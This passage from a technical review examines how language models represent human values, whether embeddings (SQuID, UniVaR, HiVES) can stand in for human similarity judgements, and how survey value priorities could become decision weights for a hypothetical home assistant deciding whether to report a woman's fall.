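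No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment, but later studies test parts of the idea. In the closest, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined 23 language models and found that many failed to keep opposed moral categories apart, or to represent some cases as more typical of a category than others. Larger models and models with more alignment training had the same problems.

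Li and colleagues then compared two ways of training on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Ordinary training on responses taught the models to give the intended judgements but hardly changed how they categorised cases internally. It also made them more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request. The other method adjusted the internal categories instead of training on responses. It improved the models' explicit judgements less but made the models consistently more resistant to adversarial prompts. Because both methods used the same annotations, this is good evidence that a more human-like structure helps a model recognise harm in unfamiliar forms. The comparison didn't test whether such a structure helps a model learn a new person's values faster.

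In a related study, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) rearranged the moral features inside Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B to match a human moral structure. The changed model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial questions.

Researchers disagree about how human-like language models' moral structure is. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recover the distinctions people make between moral concepts. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three small models from the research institute Ai2 and found that they represented six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, as distinct but related. The concerns did not fall into the two sets that moral psychologists expect, one protecting individuals and the other binding groups together. But six concerns can be split into two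 sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match could not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Giving good answers doesn't guarantee a human-like sense of similarity either. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people and models on 500 items from ETHICS, the dataset from which Wynn and colleagues took their actions. The models often gave the same verdict as most people but cited different reasons, such as harm, respect or keeping promises. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found a comparable mismatch when five models judged whistleblowers. These reasons affect how a machine generalises. If the woman praises the assistant for keeping quiet, and it concludes that she wants to spare her daughter worry, it may tell the neighbours.

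A good overall alignment score can also hide errors in the area that matters. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families sort the same 140 moral statements by priority. Some models matched the overall human structure well but distorted parts of it. An assistant could likewise match people on most pairs of actions and still misjudge the few that involve privacy.

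The evidence is firmer outside ethics. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted image-recognition models to match human judgements of visual similarity, and the models became better at generalising and at predicting their own uncertainty. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), simulated and human students learned more from teachers whose sense of similarity matched their own, as long as the teachers didn't make too many mistakes. The woman teaches the assistant in her flat, so it should matter both how consistent she is and how closely her similarity judgements match the assistant's.

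In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether similarity between two values predicts how far training on one carries over to the other. They used 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how the models' support for all 66 changed in scenarios where two values conflict. For example, if training a model on honesty raises its support for privacy from 60% of scenarios to 80%, this closes half the gap to 100% and gives a score of 0.5.

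Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they acted for or against each value predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. How a value is applied seems to matter far more for generalisation than how it is described. But the second measure compares values within the models, so it could predict what a model will learn even if people would group the values quite differently.

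## Can language-model embeddings stand in for human similarity data?

Human similarity judgements are expensive to collect. The 57 values in Schwartz's original survey make 1,596 pairs. Collecting 20 ratings per pair, roughly as many as Wynn and colleagues collected for their actions, would take 31,920 judgements. An embedding model needs to process each text only once, turning it into a list of numbers that a computer can use to calculate the similarity of every pair. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) embedded the 57 items of the revised portrait questionnaire in under 20 minutes on a 2018 laptop. A home assistant could compare events in the flat the same way, without asking the woman how alike they are.

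### Similarity as an angle

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. If each list of numbers is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cosine similarity of *a* and *b* = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when their vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

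Plain embeddings rarely give negative numbers, even for values that conflict. Texts about power and texts about equality share a topic, since both concern who ranks above whom, and they use many of the same words. Questionnaire items also share their phrasing, because nearly all of them begin "It is important to her". Suppose an embedding has just three numbers, and the first reflects what all the items have in common:

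| Item | Embedding | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Power | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Equality | (4, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Novelty | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Tradition | (4, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

The cosine similarity of power and equality is 15/17, or 0.88, and that of power and novelty is 16/17, or 0.94. A learning algorithm that used these numbers as its similarity table would apply almost all of the praise it received for an act of equality to an act of domination.

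### Subtracting what the items share

Earlier researchers dealt with the missing negative numbers by retraining the embedding model on contradictory sentences, or by ignoring the sign altogether. Pellert and colleagues use simple subtraction, in a method they call SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials). It works as follows:

1. Embed each of the 57 items, averaging the versions with "him" and "her".
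2. Average all 57 embeddings to get one "questionnaire embedding".
3. Subtract this average from every item.
4. Average the three items for each of the nineteen values.
5. Correlate the resulting lists for every pair of values.

In the example, the average of the four items is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting it from each item gives power and equality a similarity of −1, and power and novelty a similarity of 0. These match the idealised value circle, where opposites correlate at −1 and neighbours at 0.

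After the subtraction, the embeddings must sum to zero, as centred survey ratings do. This pushes their correlations down and guarantees that some are negative, whatever the items are about. Negative correlations are therefore evidence that the method works only if they appear for the right pairs.

### How closely SQuID matches the surveys

For the 171 pairs of values, similarities from the best embedding model correlated at 0.74 with the human data, explaining about 55% of the variance. The human data were correlations between importance ratings from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups, not similarity judgements. The test therefore shows that embeddings can partly predict which values the same people tend to rate highly.

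Pellert and colleagues also drew an MDS map from the embeddings and lined it up with the human map by a Procrustes comparison. They then measured the match on each axis, where 1 is perfect and 0.85 to 0.94 counts as fair:

| Embedding model | Internal consistency | Match on first axis | Match on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
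| Jina | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| MPNet, trained on personality items | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Only the first model came close to a fair match on both axes, and the headline results are for that model. It was also the leading open model on a general test of text similarity, which gives some reason to choose it in advance. But another good embedding model would have produced a much worse map of values.

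Internal consistency measures how closely the three items for each value agree. The best model's 0.77 doesn't show an improvement on the human average of 0.70, because the two figures measure different things. In a survey, items agree if the people who say yes to one also say yes to the others. For embeddings, Pellert and colleagues treated each number in an embedding as a respondent, so items agree if their wording is similar. The model's highest figures were for concern for nature (0.92) and societal security (0.91), where the items naturally share vocabulary about nature or one's country.

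Tests against direct similarity judgements are less encouraging. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment with 50 actions, none of the sixteen embedding models reached a correlation of 0.40 with people's judgements, though the experiment used plain embeddings and subtracting the average might have helped. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed 115 people two pairs of everyday words or pictures at a time and asked which pair was more similar. Seven text embedding models matched people's choices in 57% to 69% of the word comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

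People also disagreed with one another, agreeing on only 53% of the comparisons that exactly two people had judged. That figure probably comes mostly from comparisons that mixed words and pictures, so it isn't an upper limit on how well the text models can match human judgments. The word pairs were also random, and a person choosing between two unrelated pairs may have no real opinion. The study is a reason not to treat cosine similarity as a measurement of what people think, but it provides little evidence about values in particular.

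### Embeddings trained on values

A general embedding reflects a text's topic and style as well as the values it expresses, so researchers have trained embeddings to reflect mainly values. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) built one called UniVaR, described in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*. They took 87 values from sources including Schwartz, Rokeach and the World Values Survey, and had language models write questions to bring out each one. After checking and paraphrasing, they had 21,480 questions, which they translated into 25 languages and asked chat models to answer. They then translated all the answers into English so that an answer's language would not reveal its source. The process produced about a million question-answer pairs.

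UniVaR learns by contrast. The program takes two sets of answers from the same source, such as ChatGPT in French, and compares the first set with the second and with sets from other sources. The training loss, called InfoNCE, is

loss = −log( exp(*s*₊/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*/*τ*) )

where *s*₊ is the similarity of the matching sets, the sum runs over all the candidates including the match, and *τ* is a constant that controls how sharply the program separates them. Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.9, two other candidates have 0.5 and 0.1, and *τ* is 0.5. The match then gets 61% of the total and the loss is 0.50. Training adjusts the embeddings to push that share towards 100%, where the loss is zero.

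Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested whether an answer's embedding can be used to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language produced it. Comparing each answer with its nearest neighbours identified the right combination 20.4% of the time with UniVaR embeddings and at most 4.0% with plain embeddings, where chance is 0.8%. The gap was smaller with a trained classifier, which scored 18.7% with UniVaR and 11.8% with plain embeddings. *CALM* (2026), which presents a later method, reports nearest-neighbour accuracy between 17.5% and 21.5% for UniVaR on four sources of questions, so the result doesn't depend on one questionnaire.

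UniVaR could be identifying sources partly by their style rather than their values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested this with questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code. UniVaR was much worse at identifying the source from these answers, so style probably doesn't explain most of the result. On a map of the embeddings, Indonesian, Malay and Arabic answers were close together, although Arabic is unrelated to the other two languages. This also suggests that the embeddings reflect something cultural.

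UniVaR, however, compares speakers, and the assistant needs to compare values and events. UniVaR places two answers close together because similar sources gave them, so its map doesn't show whether security is closer to conformity or to stimulation. Someone could in principle train such an embedding on people's writing, with each person as a source, and use it to find people whose values resemble the woman's, but that would require a great deal of text from each person.

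### A tree of values

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, trained an embedding called HiVES that does compare values. They collected over 100,000 short texts from six existing datasets and gave each one a place in a hierarchy, such as conservation, then security, then personal security. Seven language models voted at each level, and people settled the cases the models could not. The models also labelled whether each text supported or opposed its value.

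Kim and colleagues trained HiVES in two stages. The first pulled texts together if they shared a branch of the hierarchy and a direction, and pushed the others apart. The second aligned Schwartz's values with moral foundations, rights and duties using 274 shared reference sentences, such as "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions". HiVES was over 20% better than both UniVaR and the general embedding model it was built on at ranking texts by closeness, and over 50% better on a correlation with target similarities.

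Those targets come from the same hierarchy as the training labels. A pair of texts gets one point for each level it shares and half a point for sharing a direction. For a text that supports personal security, the targets are:

| Other text | Target similarity |
|---|---|
| Supports personal security | 3.5 |
| Opposes personal security | 3.0 |
| Supports societal security | 2.5 |
| Supports conformity | 1.5 |
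| Supports benevolence | 0.5 |
| Supports stimulation | 0.5 |

HiVES had trained on labels of this kind and the other two embeddings had not, so its lead shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that people would judge similarity the same way, and two features of the targets make that doubtful. First, a text that supports personal security counts as closer to one that opposes it than to one that supports societal security. "I want someone to know if I fall" would therefore be very similar to "I don't want anyone to know if I fall", although these are opposite instructions for an assistant. Second, the targets omit the circular structure of Schwartz's theory. They place benevolence and stimulation equally far from security, although in the theory self-transcendence (which includes benevolence) borders conservation (which includes security), and openness to change (which includes stimulation)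 lies opposite conservation. An embedding could score perfectly on this test without capturing which values conflict.

### Steering models towards a profile

HiVES is one part of a larger system for making language models express chosen values at chosen strengths. To measure strength, Kim and colleagues had language models compare pairs of texts, then used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores from −10 to 10. Here too, models disagreed less when comparing texts than when rating them directly, with disagreement about whether a text supported or opposed the value falling from 48% to 29%. Each value has its own scale, so a 5 for security and a 5 for self-direction don't mean that a text supports both equally.

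Kim and colleagues then prompted ten models, mostly from 2025, to answer 500 questions as someone who strongly or slightly endorsed or rejected a given value. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 changed the most in both directions. Across values, the models' expression of conformity hardly changed, hedonism went up more easily than down, and security mostly went down because the models already expressed it strongly.

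Combinations of values were harder to control. The effects of two similar values roughly added up, but with two opposed values the models tended to favour one at the other's expense. With five values, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the answer, and a value in mild tension with it could fall even when the prompt called for more of it. An assistant prompted to value the woman's self-direction strongly and her security slightly might therefore give security less attention than the prompt specified.

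Kim and colleagues built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in a set of American opinion polls, using HiVES to estimate how relevant each value was to each answer. They then had three models use the profiles to predict each group's most common answers. Compared with prompts that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't establish how much of them came from the embedding, because the profiles also contained information from the group's own answers that the simpler prompts lacked.

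### Directions inside language models

Researchers can also look for the structure of values in a language model's internal activity. Han, Lim and colleagues did this in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026) for Schwartz's ten values, mainly with the open models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries and had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each answer expressed a given value. They then computed a direction for each value by taking the average activity during answers that expressed it and subtracting the average during answers that did not.

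They found each direction twice, once from ordinary answers and once from answers to prompts such as "You value Stimulation", and extracted the part the two had in common. In one Qwen model, two axes accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions, so the shared directions lie close to a plane. Their arrangement also resembled the value circle. A Procrustes comparison gave a fit of about 0.6 to 0.7 (as a share of variance) for the four higher-order groups, and the match for the ten separate values was better than chance.

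Two further results suggest that the shared directions are related to values. The parts that differed between prompted and ordinary answers did not form a circle. When Han and colleagues added the full directions to a model's activity, its questionnaire answers moved towards the chosen value by about two points on a six-point scale. Directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

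The labels could have produced part of the circle, though. If GPT-4o-mini tends to label the same answers as expressing both benevolence and universalism, the two averages draw on many of the same answers and their directions will be similar. The prompts also included definitions of the values. Han and colleagues checked the labels against human annotators, which shows that the labels were sensible but doesn't remove the overlap. The overlap might be correct, since kind acts often serve both values, but the method can't distinguish overlap in the answers from overlap that comes from how the labelling model represents Schwartz's theory.

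### Recall or inference

The portrait questionnaire, its scoring key and hundreds of papers about the value circle are on the internet, so language models have very probably been trained on them. A model might place conformity, tradition and security together only because many texts in its training data do. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't consider it crucial, because they gave the models no information about the test's purpose and their best model is of moderate size.

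Neither reason is strong. An embedding reflects its training whether or not anyone states a purpose, and a model with seven billion parameters is easily large enough to memorize 57 sentences. The differences between embedding models are better evidence against simple recall, because Google's Gemini model was presumably trained on the questionnaire too, but its map matched the human one less well. Exposure to the questionnaire may still have helped all of the models.

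If the models did infer the structure, they probably inferred it from the ordinary meanings of words. That fits Coelho and colleagues' finding that people's judgements of meaning produce a similar map. It also fits Pakizeh and colleagues' concern that survey respondents answer related items alike partly because the words are related. Part of the 55% might then come from wording that affects people and models in the same way.

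For the 57 items, it hardly matters whether a model has memorised the structure, because the human data already exist. Embeddings are useful only where there are no human data, such as for a fall, a missed tablet or a letter from the bank, and memorised structure would not help with these.

An embedding model gives the woman and her daughter the same similarities, although people's individual maps of values differ. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey into several types by their scores on the ten values, but it still places everyone on the same map. The assistant could start from the embedding and learn personal weights that stretch it, as INDSCAL does, though it would need some judgements from the woman.

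Like the human maps, an embedding contains no information about which values people put first. Suppose everyone in a survey reversed their values, so that a centred score of +1 became −1 and vice versa. People who had put kindness first would now put power first, but every correlation between values, and therefore the map, would stay the same.

### Checks that could tell them apart

Researchers could write new items after a model's training has ended, collect human ratings, and see whether the embeddings predict them. Zheng and colleagues have done part of this with 140 moral statements, but they designed the statements to cover Schwartz's nineteen values, so a model could still use the theory to guess which statements belong together. Everyday events that nobody has classified would be a harder test and closer to what the assistant needs.

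The most informative items are the ones on which Schwartz's theory and people disagree. For example, participants in Coelho and colleagues' study placed privacy on the opposite side from where Schwartz's model puts it. An embedding that matched the theory would suggest recall, while one that matched the participants would look more like inference. But that study is also public, so a model could have recalled its results too, and researchers would need to find new disagreements of the same kind.

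Another check is to use languages in which little has been written about the theory. Han and colleagues' English directions transferred to four languages, all of them well documented. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) covers seven types of values in 16 languages, and Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that value concepts can vary between languages and transfer better in one direction than the other. A poor match in a rarer language would be hard to interpret, because embeddings are generally worse in such languages. Researchers would first have to confirm that the model handles ordinary word similarities in that language.

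Groups whose values depart from the standard circle, such as Schwartz and Cieciuch's respondents in Ghana, could help test whether embeddings merely recall that circle. Pellert and colleagues propose comparing embeddings with the value maps of individual countries, though their aim is to detect cultural bias. If embeddings trained on Ghanaian writing reproduced the Ghanaian departures, recall of the standard circle couldn't explain the match. If they produced the standard circle instead, that would be a reason for the assistant not to rely on them for anyone whose values are organised unusually.

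## Can survey priorities serve as weights in a decision?

Maps of values contain no trade-off weights, so the home assistant has to get them from another source, and the woman's survey scores are the obvious one.

### The weighted sum

The standard model multiplies how far an action serves each value by that value's weight, and adds up the results:

total(*a*) = *w*₁*g*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*g*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ(*a*)

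Here *g*₁(*a*) is the grounding's score for action *a* on the first value, *w*₁ is that value's weight, and the weights sum to 1. The assistant takes the action with the highest total. Wang (2025) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that self-driving cars choose their paths this way, with weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune those weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about risk. Weights from a survey would at least have some connection to what people care about.

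Suppose the woman scores 5 for self-direction and 4 for security on a scale from 1 to 6. Action A, keeping quiet, serves self-direction to degree 0.75 and security to degree 0.10. Action B, calling the daughter, serves them to degrees 0.40 and 0.75. If *w* is the weight on self-direction, A wins when

0.75*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*) > 0.40*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *w* > 0.65. Whether her weight is above 0.65 depends on how the assistant converts the scores:

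| Conversion of 5 and 4 | Weight on self-direction | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by their sum | 0.556 | B |
| Number the answers from 0 to 5, then divide by the sum | 0.571 | B |
| Softmax | 0.731 | A |
| Halve both scores, then softmax | 0.622 | B |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.750 | A |

Dividing by the sum makes the weights depend on where the scale starts. Centred scores, which here would be 0.5 and −0.5, sum to zero, so they can't be divided this way. With security at 4, self-direction would have to score over 7.4 for A to win, which is impossible on a six-point scale.

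Softmax, a formula common in machine learning, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. The weights then depend only on the gaps between scores, so centring the scores doesn't change the weights, but changing the size of the scale's steps does. A gap of 0.62 points is enough for A to win, and random error in one questionnaire could easily produce a gap that large.

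The rank-order centroid uses only the fact that self-direction comes first. Any weight between 0.5 and 1 fits that order, and the method takes their average. Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* surveys methods like this, which produce plausible weights when people can't state exact trade-offs.

### Why decision analysts ask about swings

None of these conversions is the right one. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a trade-off as a comparison between amounts of gain and loss, but the question "how important is security to you?" doesn't specify any amounts. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, object that weights based on importance alone have no mathematical definition.

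The British government's guidance for analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight in this choice.

The same thing can happen in the woman's flat. Suppose she gives 10 points to each percentage point cut from her yearly risk of lying hurt overnight, and 30 points to having full rather than no control over who hears about her health. If the available actions leave her with a risk between 1% and 6%, going from the worst to the best outcome for security is worth 50 points. The weights are then 50/80 (0.625) for security and 30/80 (0.375) for control.

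Now she gets an alarm, and the risk is between 1% and 2% whatever the assistant does. That difference in security is worth only 10 points, so the weights become 0.25 for security and 0.75 for control. She cares about safety as much as before and would fill in a questionnaire the same way. But if the assistant rescaled the risk scores to the new range and kept the old weights, it would call her daughter to remove one percentage point of risk (worth 10 points), even if the call took away half her control (worth 15 points).

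Decision analysts therefore use swing weighting. The interviewer describes the worst and best outcome for each value, then asks the person to imagine them all at their worst and pick the one they would most like to move to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. If the woman picks control over her own affairs and gives the security swing 40 points, the weights are 100/140 and 40/140, or about 0.71 and 0.29. She would then favour action A, provided that the assistant's grounding scores the same worst and best outcomes as 0 and 1.

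*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on whether people take attribute ranges into account when they assign weights. When people rated importance directly, as value surveys ask them to, their weights didn't change with the ranges. When they judged swings or stated trade-offs, the weights did change, though less than they should have. Stated trade-offs also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did, so even careful interviews produce different weights depending on the method.

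One remedy is to use the same worst and best outcomes for every decision of the same type, which a British manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, calls global scaling. If the woman's security scale always runs from a 6% risk to a 1% risk, her weight of 0.625 can stay the same after she gets the alarm. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% now covers only a fifth of the scale and adds 0.125 to the total. Losing half her control subtracts about 0.19, so the assistant correctly keeps quiet.

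Importance does matter to a weight, though. Parnell and Trainor's own method places each objective in a grid by its importance to the decision and by how much the options vary on it. An objective must get more weight than any other that is lower on one of these and no higher on the other. US Army analysts used the grid to help compare about 100 bases before the closures of 2005. A value survey might help to rate the objectives' importance. But the grid has no rule for comparing a very important objective on which the options barely differ with a moderately important one on which they differ a lot. Someone has to judge such cases, and the fall could easily be one.

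The assistant can also check how much the exact weights matter. In one of the British guidance's examples, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others to compensate, puts a different option first by half a point out of 100. In the woman's case, the assistant only needs to know whether her weight on self-direction is above 0.65. It would find this out better by describing the two actions and asking which she prefers than by any conversion of her scores.

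### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the assistant can keep the fall entirely secret (scoring 1 for self-direction and 0 for security), call the daughter at once (0 and 1), or keep quiet unless the woman falls again that month (0.45 and 0.45). If the two weights sum to 1, the compromise always totals 0.45. One of the weights must be at least 0.5, so the better of the other two options always totals at least 0.5. The assistant would therefore never choose the compromise, whatever the weights, even if it is what the woman wants.

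*ParetoChat* (2026) calls such options unsupported. No alternative is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, but no weighted sum selects them. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows that when all the compromises are unsupported, the weighted sum jumps from one extreme to the other as the weights change. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three policies in which a weighted sum can find only two.

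This isn't always a defect. If the assistant faced the same choice every week, it could alternate between the extremes and average 0.5 on both values, which beats 0.45. But the woman may see this fall as a single decision, so alternating wouldn't help her.

One fix is to use the weighted Chebyshev rule, which multiplies each value's weight by how far the action falls short of the best possible score on that value, then picks the action whose largest result is smallest. With equal weights, the compromise gets 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.275, and both extremes get 0.5, so the rule picks the compromise. According to *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026), this rule can be used to find every option that no alternative beats on all values at once. But it can favor balance too much. With equal weights, it also ranks an action that scores 0.1 on both values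 above one that scores 1 and 0.

A second fix keeps the weighted sum and changes the grounding, because a problem that seems to come from the weights can come from the grounding. The first bit of protection may matter much more than the last. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives an example in which raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. If the assistant takes the square root of every score to reflect this, 0.45 becomes 0.67, and the compromise wins whenever the weight on self-direction is between about 0.33 and 0.67.

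### Limits, strict priority and context

A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in one good offset any harm to another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that gains in user satisfaction could then offset violations of privacy or safety, which should be non-negotiable. The usual reply is to set minimum levels and discard any action that falls below them before computing the sum. This also accommodates the rights Gabriel describes, which a larger total can't override.

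The minimum is hard to choose. If the assistant requires a security score of at least 0.2, it must discard action A, whatever the woman's weights, but if it requires only 0.1, it can keep A. *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that such cut-offs can be arbitrary, and a value survey contains no information about where to set them.

Strict priority is more extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites the philosopher James Griffin's definition, in which one value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. A very large weight has the same effect when there are only a few possible outcomes, but not when outcomes vary continuously, because some difference in the first value will then always be small enough for the second to outweigh. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*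 (2026), a robotics paper, shows that other formulas for combining objectives into one number can't reproduce strict priority in such cases either.

A programmer could skip the weights and compare actions on the top-ranked value alone, using the second only to break ties. An assistant that gave security this strict priority would call the daughter to reduce a risk by one in a million. Few people want that, even if they put security first in every survey. Griffin's weaker version, in which any amount of a second value outranks more of the first once someone has enough of the first, is more plausible. The woman might care most about safety until her risk falls below 1%, and after that only about being left alone. This is another threshold, and the assistant would have to ask her where it lies.

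Weights can also depend on the circumstances. According to the Government Analysis Function's guide, a weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same however an option scores on a third. If the woman would give up some privacy for safety only when she is ill, no single pair of weights fits her. An answer of "it depends" to a question about trade-offs is a sign of this problem, and the guide advises analysts to respond by redefining the criteria. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, learning separate weights for separate conditions, as for a driver who usually puts speed first but puts sustainability first in densely populated areas.

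### Choices with no correct weights

Some philosophers deny that values always have correct weights. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. On this view, any set of weights settles real conflicts arbitrarily.

Wang claims more narrowly that particular options can be incommensurable, even though people easily compare very different values in other cases. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better. If the two had been equally good, a slight improvement to one would have settled the choice. It wouldn't have, even if he had known exactly what each option would lead to, so they weren't equally good either.

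A weighted sum can't represent a hard choice, because it gives either a winner or an exact tie, and the slightest improvement to one option breaks a tie. Listing all the options that no alternative beats on every objective doesn't identify hard choices either. In Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both options would be on the list because the first provides no cake, but nobody finds the choice hard.

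Choice data also hide the problem. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then reasoned their way to a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems because people generally have to choose one of two answers and can't say they are unable to compare them. Value surveys that use paired comparisons or best-worst scaling force choices in the same way.

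One reply, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), is that the test with a slight improvement can't distinguish incomparable options from cases in which "better than" is vague. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that the options in hard choices are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. She thinks tossing a coin is acceptable between incomparable options but not between options on a par, so machines should recognise when options are on a par and involve a person.

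Wang sketches how a machine might recognise a hard choice. The machine would hold several sets of weights, each a permissible way to balance the objectives, and act only if they all favoured the same option. A weight of 0.556 on self-direction favours B and a weight of 0.731 favours A, so the assistant would treat the choice as hard. If a better alarm raised A's security score from 0.10 to 0.15, A would win when the weight on self-direction was above 0.63 instead of 0.65. The two sets of weights would still disagree, so the choice would remain hard, which is the right result in the test with a slight improvement.

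Wang presents this as a concept and hasn't tested it. Someone would have to decide which weights are permissible. If the assistant based the range of weights on the error in the woman's survey scores, it would also find disagreement when she has a firm preference that the survey measured badly. Asking her is sensible in either case if there is time, but Wang notes that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

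### Learning weights from behaviour

Instead of converting survey scores, a program can infer weights from what someone does. The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed has two stages. It first learns the grounding, one value at a time, from pairs of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions). Each pair comes with a number showing how much better the first trajectory serves the value:

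*y* = exp(*g*₁) / (exp(*g*₁) + exp(*g*₂))

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the true scores of the two trajectories and exp(*g*) is *e* to the power *g*. If *y* is 0.5, they serve the value equally well. If it is 0.73, the first scores one unit higher. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but here it expresses a degree instead of the chance that someone picks the first option. A neural network estimates the scores, calculates the *y* they imply, and adjusts them to reduce the mismatch.

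Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that if the network reproduces every comparison and the comparisons link all the trajectories, its scores match the true ones except possibly for a constant added to every score, which cancels out when the program compares two trajectories. If the comparisons recorded only which trajectory was better, the network might get the order right but the distances between scores wrong, and a weighted sum depends on those distances.

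In the second stage, the program observes one agent's behaviour and starts with arbitrary weights. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how an agent with these weights would behave.
2. Compare how often the simulated agent and the real one take each action in each situation.
3. Raise the weight of any value that the real agent serves more than the simulated one does, and lower the weight of any value that it serves less.

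The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, whatever the danger). In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment road network based on Shanghai and balance sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (travel time). The program learned each value's grounding from 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. Combined with the true weights, the learned groundings gave the correct ranking for at least 98% of random pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and for all of them in Roadworld.

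The table shows some second-stage results, with the values in the order just given. The last column shows how often the learned grounding and weights together ranked random pairs of trajectories as the agent would.

| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 99.3% |
| Firefighters | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 | 99.4% |
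| Roadworld | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the program gave it a weight of 0.15 for this driver. The program still predicted the driver's routes perfectly, apart from ties, because roads in Roadworld that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. The error would matter if the driver bought an electric car and the link between time and fuel broke. A survey might show which of the weightings that fit the driver's behaviour is most plausible, though the study didn't try this.

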